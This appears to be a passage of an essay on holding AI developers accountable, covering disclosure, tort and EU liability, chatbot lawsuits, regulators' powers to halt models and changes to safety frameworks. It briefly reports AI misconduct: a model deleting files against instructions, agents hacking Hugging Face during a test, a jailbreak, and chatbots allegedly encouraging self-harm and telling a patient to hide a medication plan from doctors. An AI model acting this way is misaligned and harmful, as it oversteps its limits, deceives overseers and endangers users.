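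Any penalty should be for the release and not for publishing the card, because punishing disclosure would give other developers one more reason to keep quiet. The card lets careful customers protect themselves, gives researchers a problem to work on, and leaves a record that a court or regulator can use later. But disclosing the problem does not justify the release.

The release might still be defensible if, for example, the new model replaced one that deleted files twice as often. The company would then have to explain this comparison to somebody who could question and reject it. Until that happens, the company has disclosed the fault, but nobody has held it to account.

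### Facts that should stay confidential

Publishing everything would sometimes do more harm than good. The clearest case is detailed instructions for building a weapon, but companies also want to protect their methods. Google told Wan and colleagues that it does not disclose how much computing power it uses in training because competitors could combine the figure with other details, such as the model's architecture, to work out its approach. It added that attackers might use the same details to find weaknesses. Google's reasoning is plausible, since facts that are harmless separately can be revealing together.

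Some appeals to confidentiality deserve more trust than others. Google gave specific reasons for some of its refusals to disclose, and outsiders can examine and dispute those reasons. Anthropic gave the same sentence about competitive advantage and intellectual property for 27 of the 100 indicators, so a reader cannot tell which disclosures would help a competitor. Companies may also have motives that they do not mention. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from saying where their training data came from. Companies understandably want to avoid these lawsuits, but that is a poor reason for a court to let them keep their sources secret.

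A good reason to keep a fact from competitors does not justify keeping it from every forum. A regulator or an auditor can review it confidentially. This would suit a report on weapons risks, and it also works well for a narrow question, such as whether a developer trained its model on pirated books, because the public mainly needs the answer and not the full list of files.

Confidential review is a poor substitute for publication when the people who need to act can't see the findings. The hospital needed to know that the model deletes files, and a reviewer's statement that the developer had tested it properly would not have led anyone to make a backup. Companies can often publish the useful part of a sensitive fact. Eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index, including Anthropic and Google, disclosed how they protect their models from theft, and Wan and colleagues think that disclosing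 this much detail weakens security little or not at all.

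## Liability: does the developer face consequences?

The hospital that lost its patients' records would want the developer to pay for the damage, regardless of what the system card had disclosed. It could sue, or it could cancel its contract and warn other hospitals. Liability in the wide sense covers both of these consequences for the developer. Legal liability is only the duty, enforceable by a court, to compensate somebody or bear a penalty.

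A company can lose customers over a fault that breaks no law, and a large company can pay damages without losing any customers. South West Water's fine, for example, was only a small part of what the outbreak cost its owner. But a developer loses business only if its customers learn about a fault, care about it and can go elsewhere. If a criminal uses a model to empty the bank account of someone who never used it, the victim isn't a customer who can leave, and has to rely on the law.

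### What a claimant has to prove

People who suffer a wrong other than a breach of contract can sue for compensation under tort law, which in the United States consists mostly of judges' past decisions. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, examined how it applies to frontier developers. The usual claim is negligence. The claimant has to show that:

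1. the developer owed the claimant a duty to take reasonable care
2. the developer failed to take that care
3. the failure caused the injury, and the injury was foreseeable
4. the injury is of a kind the law compensates, such as physical harm or damage to property

The duty of care is usually the easiest part of a negligence claim to establish, because a company owes it to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, with or without a contract. Disputes are more often about what reasonable care required, and following industry practice may not be enough. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. Similarly, a developer that skips a cheap and useful test can't excuse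 itself merely by showing that its rivals skip it too.

Under strict liability, a defendant has to pay even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in a town. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggested in 2024 that frontier development could conceivably qualify if AI systems became able to carry out cyberattacks on their own. Unreleased models have since hacked websites. But courts rarely add to the list of dangerous activities, and they usually don't apply the rule to an object after it has left its maker's control. The rule would therefore fit an accident inside a laboratory better than harm from a model that anyone can download. A model that runs on the developer's own servers is somewhere in between.

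Product liability focuses on the product rather than the company's conduct, so the claimant has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. In practice, conduct often still matters, because many US courts ask whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer design or given a better warning. The hospital could argue that the model should have asked for confirmation before deleting anything. The developer would reply that it had published a warning, and it might also rely on a contract that limited its liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues found that US courts had mostly not treated software as a product unless it was part of a physical object, though few had considered the question.

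### Why fault and causation are hard to prove

A model's dangerous answer usually comes from its training rather than from a rule an engineer wrote, so the claimant has to show that the developer should have trained the model differently, tested it more or held it back. The best evidence, such as test results and staff warnings, is in the developer's own files. Courts have decided very few cases about general-purpose models, so nobody knows exactly how much care judges will expect.

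Proving causation means connecting the developer's choice to the model's output, and the output to the injury. The first link can be hard to prove because the same question may produce a different answer the next day, and the second because a person in a mental health crisis might have come to harm without the chatbot. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses a model to steal a victim's bank password. The victim may never discover that AI was involved, and even if she does, the developer can blame the criminal or the company that adapted the model.

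US courts often excuse a defendant when a third party's misuse was unforeseeable. AI companies will find it harder to argue that a danger was unforeseeable if they have warned of it themselves. But some courts have protected gun makers even from claims over foreseeable misuse, so the result may differ from state to state. Kierans and colleagues prefer the rule for nuclear operators, under which an operator that neglected security remains liable for harm caused by intruders.

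### Lawsuits over chatbots

Many of the early lawsuits concern chatbots, perhaps partly because chatbots leave a written record of what they told the user. In 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian who took his own life at 16, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denies this and, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, attributes his death at least partly to his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product. In other suits, families allege that ChatGPT fed a man's delusions before he killed his mother and that it helped a gunman at Florida State University.

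National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reported that a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026. The plaintiffs say ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. Coordination lets one court manage the preparation of similar cases but does not decide whether any of the claims are true.

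In a newer case, Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after she stopped taking her seizure medicine. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, her parents allege that ChatGPT gave her a 25-day plan for reducing the dose to zero and urged her to keep the plan from her doctors. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said she had used a model it has since withdrawn.

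No jury appears to have ruled on any of the ChatGPT claims, but judges have issued interim orders. In April 2026, one judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked and give his chat logs to the woman he was accused of threatening, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida ruled that a mother could proceed with product liability claims over her son's suicide against Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle that case and several others without publishing the terms.

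On 14 October 2026 eight states also sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading users about ChatGPT's safety and creating a public nuisance. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), they want changes to the product, civil penalties, damages and the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed. A deception claim avoids part of the causation problem, since a state can seek penalties without proving that a particular answer caused a particular death.

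The nearest precedents are verdicts against social media companies. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled users about the safety of its products for young people, and a California jury found Meta and Google liable for a young woman's depression. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge nixes Meta's attempts to quash star witness* (2026) reported that the New Mexico judge later added more than $500 million to the $375 million award and ordered Meta to overhaul its products for young users. Meta appealed both verdicts. By October it had also agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026). OpenAI may be in a weaker position than Meta in one respect, because its own model wrote the disputed text, whereas Meta can point to what other users posted.

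### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without waiting for an injured person to sue. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the agency began investigating AI companies in summer 2026. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

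The FTC can subpoena a company without having found wrongdoing, and it generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act. It usually seeks an order, and can ask for penalties if the company later breaks it. But Anthropic said the FTC's AI safety investigation could bring significant costs and force the company to change the design of its models (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that if developers instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that lead to real hacks, they should be liable for any harm (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*).

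### The European Union's new product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product even when it is not part of a physical object. US courts have not settled that question. The new rules cover products first put on the market from 9 December 2026. Claimants have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

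The Directive also makes proof easier:

1. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence.
2. If the developer does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
3. If the developer does disclose it but technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.
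4. The developer can rebut either presumption.

A developer cannot use its terms of service to escape this liability, and it cannot pay less because a third party contributed to the damage. A court may reduce an award if the injured person was at fault, so OpenAI's argument about misuse in the Raine case could still matter in Europe.

The Directive would not help the hospital. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, excluding data used for professional purposes. A patient who received the wrong treatment because the records were missing could have a claim. Someone refused a loan because of a biased model could claim only if the refusal led to one of the listed kinds of damage. A developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could matter a lot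 for models that fail in ways their makers did not expect.

The proposed AI Liability Directive would have filled part of the gap by setting common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for claims based on fault, but the EU abandoned it in early 2025. These claims remain under national law, so an injured business may have a harder case in one country than in another.

National governments also have to write the revised product rules into their own law, and many are late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished, twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany published its law on 27 October. Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Delay matters because an injured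 person generally cannot sue a private company directly under a directive.

German courts will be able to order disclosure from third parties as well as from the defendant. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that a court can also have an expert examine source code or training data before the opposing party sees it. This lets claimants make some use of a developer's secrets without revealing them to its competitors.

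### Harms larger than the company

Even a perfect legal system cannot make a company pay more than it has. Suppose that a developer with $50 billion in assets has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is the probability multiplied by the size of the harm:

0.1% × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year

But the developer would be bankrupt after paying $50 billion, so its expected payment is much smaller:

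0.1% × $50 billion = $50 million a year

The developer expects to pay for only 5% of the harm it creates. This percentage depends only on the developer's assets and the size of the harm, because the probability is the same in both calculations.

This distorts decisions about safety. Suppose a $100 million precaution would halve the risk, preventing $500 million of expected harm a year but saving the developer only $25 million in expected damages. Society would gain from the precaution, but a developer that considered only its legal costs would not buy it. Even the 5% figure is optimistic because it assumes that the victims win. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" liability unfair.

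Executives have other reasons to be careful. They would lose their jobs and much of their wealth if the company went bankrupt, and a bad enough catastrophe could kill them too. But their personal losses do not grow in proportion to the number of people they harm.

Compulsory insurance would make developers pay for some of the risk in advance. If a developer had to insure itself for the full $1 trillion, an insurer that judged the risk correctly would charge about $1 billion a year, plus its costs, and could charge less if the developer adopted the precaution. But insurers don't have $1 trillion to spare either. If they could cover only $200 billion on top of the developer's own $50 billion, victims would recover a quarter of their losses. Insurers would also have no past catastrophes from which to estimate the risk. If they charged every developer the same premium, insurance would give none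 of them a reason to be safer.

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Kierans and colleagues explain that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a nuclear accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Victims can expect quick payment up to that amount, but the cap does not limit the damage itself. Germany's parliament has asked the government to examine compulsory insurance for the EU representatives of foreign manufacturers, as well as a privately financed compensation fund. A fund would help people whom a bankrupt company could not pay, but it would deter carelessness only if riskier companies contributed more.

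The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a different remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a developer caused a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages to punish and deter. Suppose the developer's carelessness also creates a 10% chance each year of a $100 million accident. To make up the missing $950 million a year, a court would have to add $9.5 billion to the compensation for that accident, since 10% of $9.5 billion is $950 million. The developer could afford this, so it would have reason to take the threat seriously.

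But a court would have to estimate the probability and size of a catastrophe that never happened, and if it overestimated the probability tenfold, the award would be roughly ten times too large. The $9.5 billion is also 95 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional. A near miss that injured nobody would not normally give anyone a claim. Large penalties might also lead developers to hide their near misses. For risks of this size, rules that require precautions in advance are more promising, and van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort law if they had to choose.

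### What a judgment or a settlement measures

Suppose a hospital sues an AI developer and wins $3 million. The judgment establishes that the developer was liable for one model in one set of circumstances. It gives little information about the developer's next model, and the amount depends mainly on what the hospital lost. So a slightly careless developer with an unlucky customer may owe millions more than a reckless developer whose model has not yet hurt anyone.

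The number of lawsuits is no better as a measure of a product's safety. OpenAI faces dozens, but it says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. A rival with fewer lawsuits may have a safer product or fewer users. The count also leaves out harms that people cannot trace or that are too small to be worth suing over.

A settlement may reveal little about the strength of a claim, because a company may pay to end a weak claim when a trial would cost more, or settle a strong one to keep embarrassing documents out of court. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that the vast majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment, and that a final judgment can take years or decades. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Design to Prevent Youth Mental Health Harms* (2026) calls litigation retrospective, case-specific and slow, but credits it with exposing emerging harms.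 The evidence is often the most useful product of a lawsuit. In the states' federal case against Meta, the judge ordered the company to hand over data linking internal documents to specific people.

### Audits and safety frameworks as evidence of care

Courts need a standard of conduct to judge whether a developer was negligent, and safety frameworks can help provide one. The hospital's lawyers might show that several developers' frameworks require a delay in releasing any model that deletes files against instructions. An expert could testify that careful developers follow this practice, and the jury would decide whether releasing the model without that delay was unreasonable. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. Kierans and colleagues conclude that voluntary standards, such as the US government's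 AI Risk Management Framework, can therefore have legal force.

A company's own policy is weaker evidence than a practice shared across the industry, because a company may promise more than reasonable care requires. If courts treated every such promise as a legal minimum, companies would promise less.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for how its models should behave, makes refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a rule that users cannot override, but gives its guidance on medical advice less authority. Lawyers for Bowen Wan's parents argue that OpenAI therefore "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed". The difference is good evidence that OpenAI could have written a stricter rule on medical advice, but weaker evidence that the rule would have worked, since dangerous medical advice may be harder for a model to recognise than copied text.

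An audit can help either side. If an auditor had reported the deleted files before the release, the hospital could show that the developer knew about the danger. If the auditor had looked for such deletions, with enough access to find them, and found none, the developer could show that it had taken a sensible precaution. An audit that covered only weapons risks would be irrelevant to the hospital's claim. Under the European rules, a favourable audit is less useful to the developer because being careful is not a defence. An unfavourable audit could be very damaging, because a developer can hardly argue that nobody could have discovered a defect its own auditor found.

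## Controllability: can anyone make the developer change course?

The hospital that lost its records could win damages while the developer kept selling the model that deleted them. Getting the model off the market requires controllability, which means that someone with authority over the developer can make it act, change or stop.

### Control of the company and control of the model

AI researchers usually use "control" to mean a developer's control of its model, not anyone's control of the developer. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical control from institutional control. Technical control is whether people can monitor, constrain or stop an AI system. Institutional control is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. For example, Microsoft's draft code of conduct requires that its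 models never resist being shut down, but it doesn't specify who is able to shut them down or who makes that decision.

Suppose a founder holds most of the votes in a company whose model does exactly what he asks. Tests show that the model helps people make explosives, but he decides to release it anyway, and no law forbids the release. Nobody can overrule him, even though his engineers control the model.

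A developer can also be controllable but unable to recall its model. Suppose a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and thousands of people download them. When a regulator orders the model withdrawn, the company complies within the hour, but the downloaded copies go on running.

### Shareholders, boards and staff

Shareholders elect directors, who can replace the chief executive, but outside investors have little power where a founder holds most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. Investors can also refuse to fund the next model, but they may prefer the company to go faster. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed computing deals worth up to $517 billion in eleven months. Investors who have financed commitments on that scale have little reason to ask for a pause.

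A board's strongest power is to dismiss the chief executive. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left. The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman but could not keep him out without losing most of the staff.

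OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Its non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release. But at the time of the change, nearly the same people sat on the foundation's board and the company's. The committee's decisions are not public, as Just Security points out, so outsiders cannot tell how often it has objected.

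Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic designed it in 2023 to elect a growing share of the directors, eventually a majority. The trustees can change who governs the company, but that is a slow way to stop a particular release. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

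Employees cannot give the company orders, but they can refuse to work. Their threat to do so in 2023 succeeded because almost everyone joined it, and they used it to defeat the board that was supposed to supervise their chief executive. Smaller protests have less force. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies urged them to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI. Both companies were reportedly negotiating to take up the military arrangement that Anthropic had rejected.

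### An order that Anthropic obeyed

Governments have the clearest authority over developers, and in June 2026 the US government used it. A reported jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, had alarmed officials. They first asked Anthropic to pause the release of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without success, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department sent a binding letter that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the models.

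Anthropic cut off every customer that night to make sure it complied. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said the jailbreak had revealed only minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June but kept the power to reimpose them. Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models.

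Rosenbacke and colleagues say that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. That is a fair description of outside evaluators, but the June order shows that the US government can do more. The order rested on export law, though, which is an odd basis for dealing with a danger inside the United States. It restricted access to finished models but did not stop Anthropic from training new ones.

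### Can one company slow down alone?

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared their position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. The invented numbers below illustrate the dilemma, with higher numbers meaning better results for the company.

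| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company slows** | 3 | 0 |
| **Company races** | 4 | 1 |

The company gains by racing whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 1, though each would have got 3 if both had slowed. Suppose a government imposes a penalty of 2 on any company that races. Racing is then worth 2 if the rival slows and −1 if it doesn't, so slowing is better in both cases. The penalty works only if it applies to every serious competitor, and an American order would not bind a Chinese developer.

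When companies say they "cannot slow down alone", they are therefore describing what they would lose by slowing down. Each company's management has the authority to stop its own work, and Altman said that a security breach in July had forced OpenAI to pause model training. The companies may be right that they would lose their position if they paused for long while rivals carried on. But they also benefit from saying so, because it presents a choice their leaders make as a problem that only governments can fix.

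Promises to give way to a competitor do not give outsiders control over a developer either. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies, and no outsider can invoke the promise.

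Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a contract that would give an independent supervisor inside each company the power to stop certain actions, such as starting a very large training run. The contract would take effect only once a set number of companies had signed, so no company would have to go first. They model the supervisor on bank supervisors, whom banks cannot dismiss and who can begin with questions and escalate to orders. They concede that a company facing a costly stop could withdraw from the contract or move the work elsewhere, and that lasting supervision would need a law.

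### Proposals for a public power to halt a model

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the Department of Homeland Security such a power. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July. It applies to systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing power, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. It would work as follows:

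1. The company maintains the technical ability to cut off users and shut the system down.
2. If the department finds that a serious incident has occurred, it can order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown.
3. The company confirms that it has obeyed, and officials verify this through an audit, an inspection or other forensic review.
4. The company can ask the department to reconsider and can go to court, but its request to the department does not suspend the order.

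Only the second step concerns controllability, since the first is about control of the model. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the government would have no switch of its own, so its power would depend on the company obeying. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. That would ruin a company earning $500 million a year. But a company earning $36.5 billion a year from its models takes in $100 million a day, and might find it cheaper to pay the penalty than to comply. The department could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a court order would be harder to ignore.

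The bill's larger weakness is that the department could act only after a serious incident, such as an unintended action that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage, or a system interfering with its own shutdown. Events during structured testing do not count. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the July breach, in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill might not have covered that breach, although its sponsors cite it as a reason to pass the bill.

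A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This could prevent irreversible harm, but it relies more on an official's prediction, and an official who dislikes a company might be too quick to predict a catastrophe. Congress has passed neither bill, and the Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November.

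### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute over military contracts shows why people might distrust such powers. Anthropic had supplied its model Claude to US defence agencies since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to accept "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, which shows how much a large customer can obtain from a developer. But it kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

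The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained by email that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law was not written with AI surveillance in mind. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a risk under two laws.

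The courts split over the two designations. In August the California court struck down one as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. It found that the limits existed only in the contract and that Anthropic had no access to Claude once the military deployed it. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse military tasks, and considered the company's good intentions irrelevant, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The findings are compatible, since a company with no access to a delivered model can still train the next version to refuse. The dissenting judge argued that the law did not cover "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's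 *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

The best argument that obeying would have made Anthropic more accountable is that people who answer to voters should decide how a country fights. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off a war's funding, but neither can remove Amodei. On this view, a company that sets limits on military operations is using power that no citizen gave it, whereas "all lawful uses" would have left the limits to legislators and judges. If the law on surveillance is out of date, Congress should change it, rather than a supplier writing its own version into a contract. The next supplier to impose conditions might also choose much worse ones.

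The best case for "no" is that the Pentagon was acting as a customer. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's side argued in court that a customer can take its money elsewhere. But a customer has no authority over what a supplier agrees to sell. The people the military might watch or kill by mistake also have a claim on the company, and dropping the limits would have removed one of their few protections. Anthropic also knew more than the Pentagon about where its model fails. Giving in to the threat, which a court later found unlawful, would have made the company answerable to whoever could hurt it most.

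The second case is stronger on these facts, because the government never issued a binding order to remove the limits. If it had used the Defense Production Act and the courts had upheld the order, refusing would have defied a lawful authority. Anthropic obeyed that kind of authority in June, although it disagreed. Obeying an order to halt a model is also easier to justify than obeying an order to remove a safeguard, because a mistaken halt usually wastes money and time, whereas people may die if a safeguard is wrongly removed.

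The Pentagon held Anthropic to account in Bovens's sense, even though it didn't control the company. Anthropic gave its reasons for refusing, the Pentagon rejected them, and the company says the designation cost it billions of dollars.

### Evidence of controllability

The most direct evidence is a record of orders and how the company responded. Obeying many orders proves little if officials asked only for things the company already wanted to do. An expensive order that the company thinks is mistaken is a much better test, so the June shutdown is informative even though it is only one case. The record should also include requests. Anthropic refused the informal request to pause its release, while OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model that month when the government asked. Many other requests probably never become public, so outsiders likely see an incomplete record.

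A company can also test its stopping procedures before it needs them. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every company to name the person who can stop a system, give the date the arrangement began, publish a measurable result, and show that someone has used or tested the stop under independent observation. If nobody has, the company should say so. The standard is sensible, though three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing such decisions and so have an interest in the idea. Anthropic received the June order at 5:21 pm and cut off its customers the same night. This shows that a company can take only hours to withdraw a model it hosts, but not that it could stop a model that was resisting shutdown.

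The board's formal powers are the easiest evidence to check. A company's governing documents should show who can dismiss the directors, which body, if any, can halt a release, and who can take that power away. The same checks apply to the board committees that AI companies promised in a White House accord in September 2026. But formal powers may go unused. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad authority over Credit Suisse and had voiced concerns for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

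## Responsibility: does the developer follow the rules?

Regulators do not always use their powers, so it matters whether a developer follows the law, professional standards and its own policies without being ordered to. Responsibility in this sense differs from causing harm and from deserving blame. A developer that files a required safety report a week late has broken a rule, even if the delay hurt nobody. The developer whose model deleted the hospital's records helped cause the loss, but it may not have broken any rule by releasing the model.

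The political theorist Dennis Thompson holds in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) that people are morally responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance is no excuse if it was deliberate or negligent. It is often easier to establish whether someone followed a rule than whether they are morally responsible, because an observer can compare their conduct with the rule's text. That advantage disappears when the text is vague or the developer can rewrite it.

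### Three sources of rules

The rules for AI developers come from three sources, which differ mainly in who controls them.

| Source | Example | Who writes and amends it | Who decides what it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Legislators | Courts |
| Professional standards | ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI | Standards bodies and professional associations | Those bodies and independent auditors |
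| The developer's safety framework | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The developer | The developer, at least at first |

A developer has more control over its own safety framework than over laws or standards. It writes the rules, interprets them, gathers most of the evidence on whether it complied, and can amend them if they become inconvenient. Companies can also lobby legislators and sit on standards committees, but outsiders have a say in those laws and standards too.

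OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet its legal obligations in California and Europe. Several senior officers and an internal safety group may propose changes to it, and the legal department oversees the process. Material changes go to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", but OpenAI does not state whether either can veto them. The company has to publish these changes and its reasons for them within 30 days.

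Developers are well placed to write some of their own rules because they know their models better than legislators do and can revise a policy within weeks when a new danger appears. Anthropic (2026) says its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, led it to develop better filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first version. California law now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

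### Rules that changed

Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023 and was on its eighth version by May 2026. In its public change log, Anthropic (2026) admits to some early shortfalls. In 2024, for example, it completed a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The delay was minor, but the developer had an unusual power to loosen a rule after breaking it.

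In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards. On 14 May, before the release, it narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The list had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor. Changes like this deserve close scrutiny because a company is most likely to judge a requirement excessive when meeting it becomes expensive.

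The other change concerned Anthropic's 2023 promise to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had not fully done so. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It later added that its current policy set capability thresholds for ASL-4, although the policy lacked the detailed warning-sign tests that the original promise covered. Anthropic therefore kept to the rule in force in May 2025 but not to its earlier promise. An employee who joined because of that promise could fairly complain, even though Anthropic had published the change.

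The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the safety levels "implicitly" required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its precautions fell behind. Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite:

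1. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold.
2. The political climate had turned against regulation.
3. No company could meet some of the higher requirements alone. A RAND report on protecting model weights, for example, called the highest level of security "currently not possible".

The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also sets "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals, which the company grades itself on. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had met one of these goals ahead of schedule by completing an automated system for finding ways past its safeguards.

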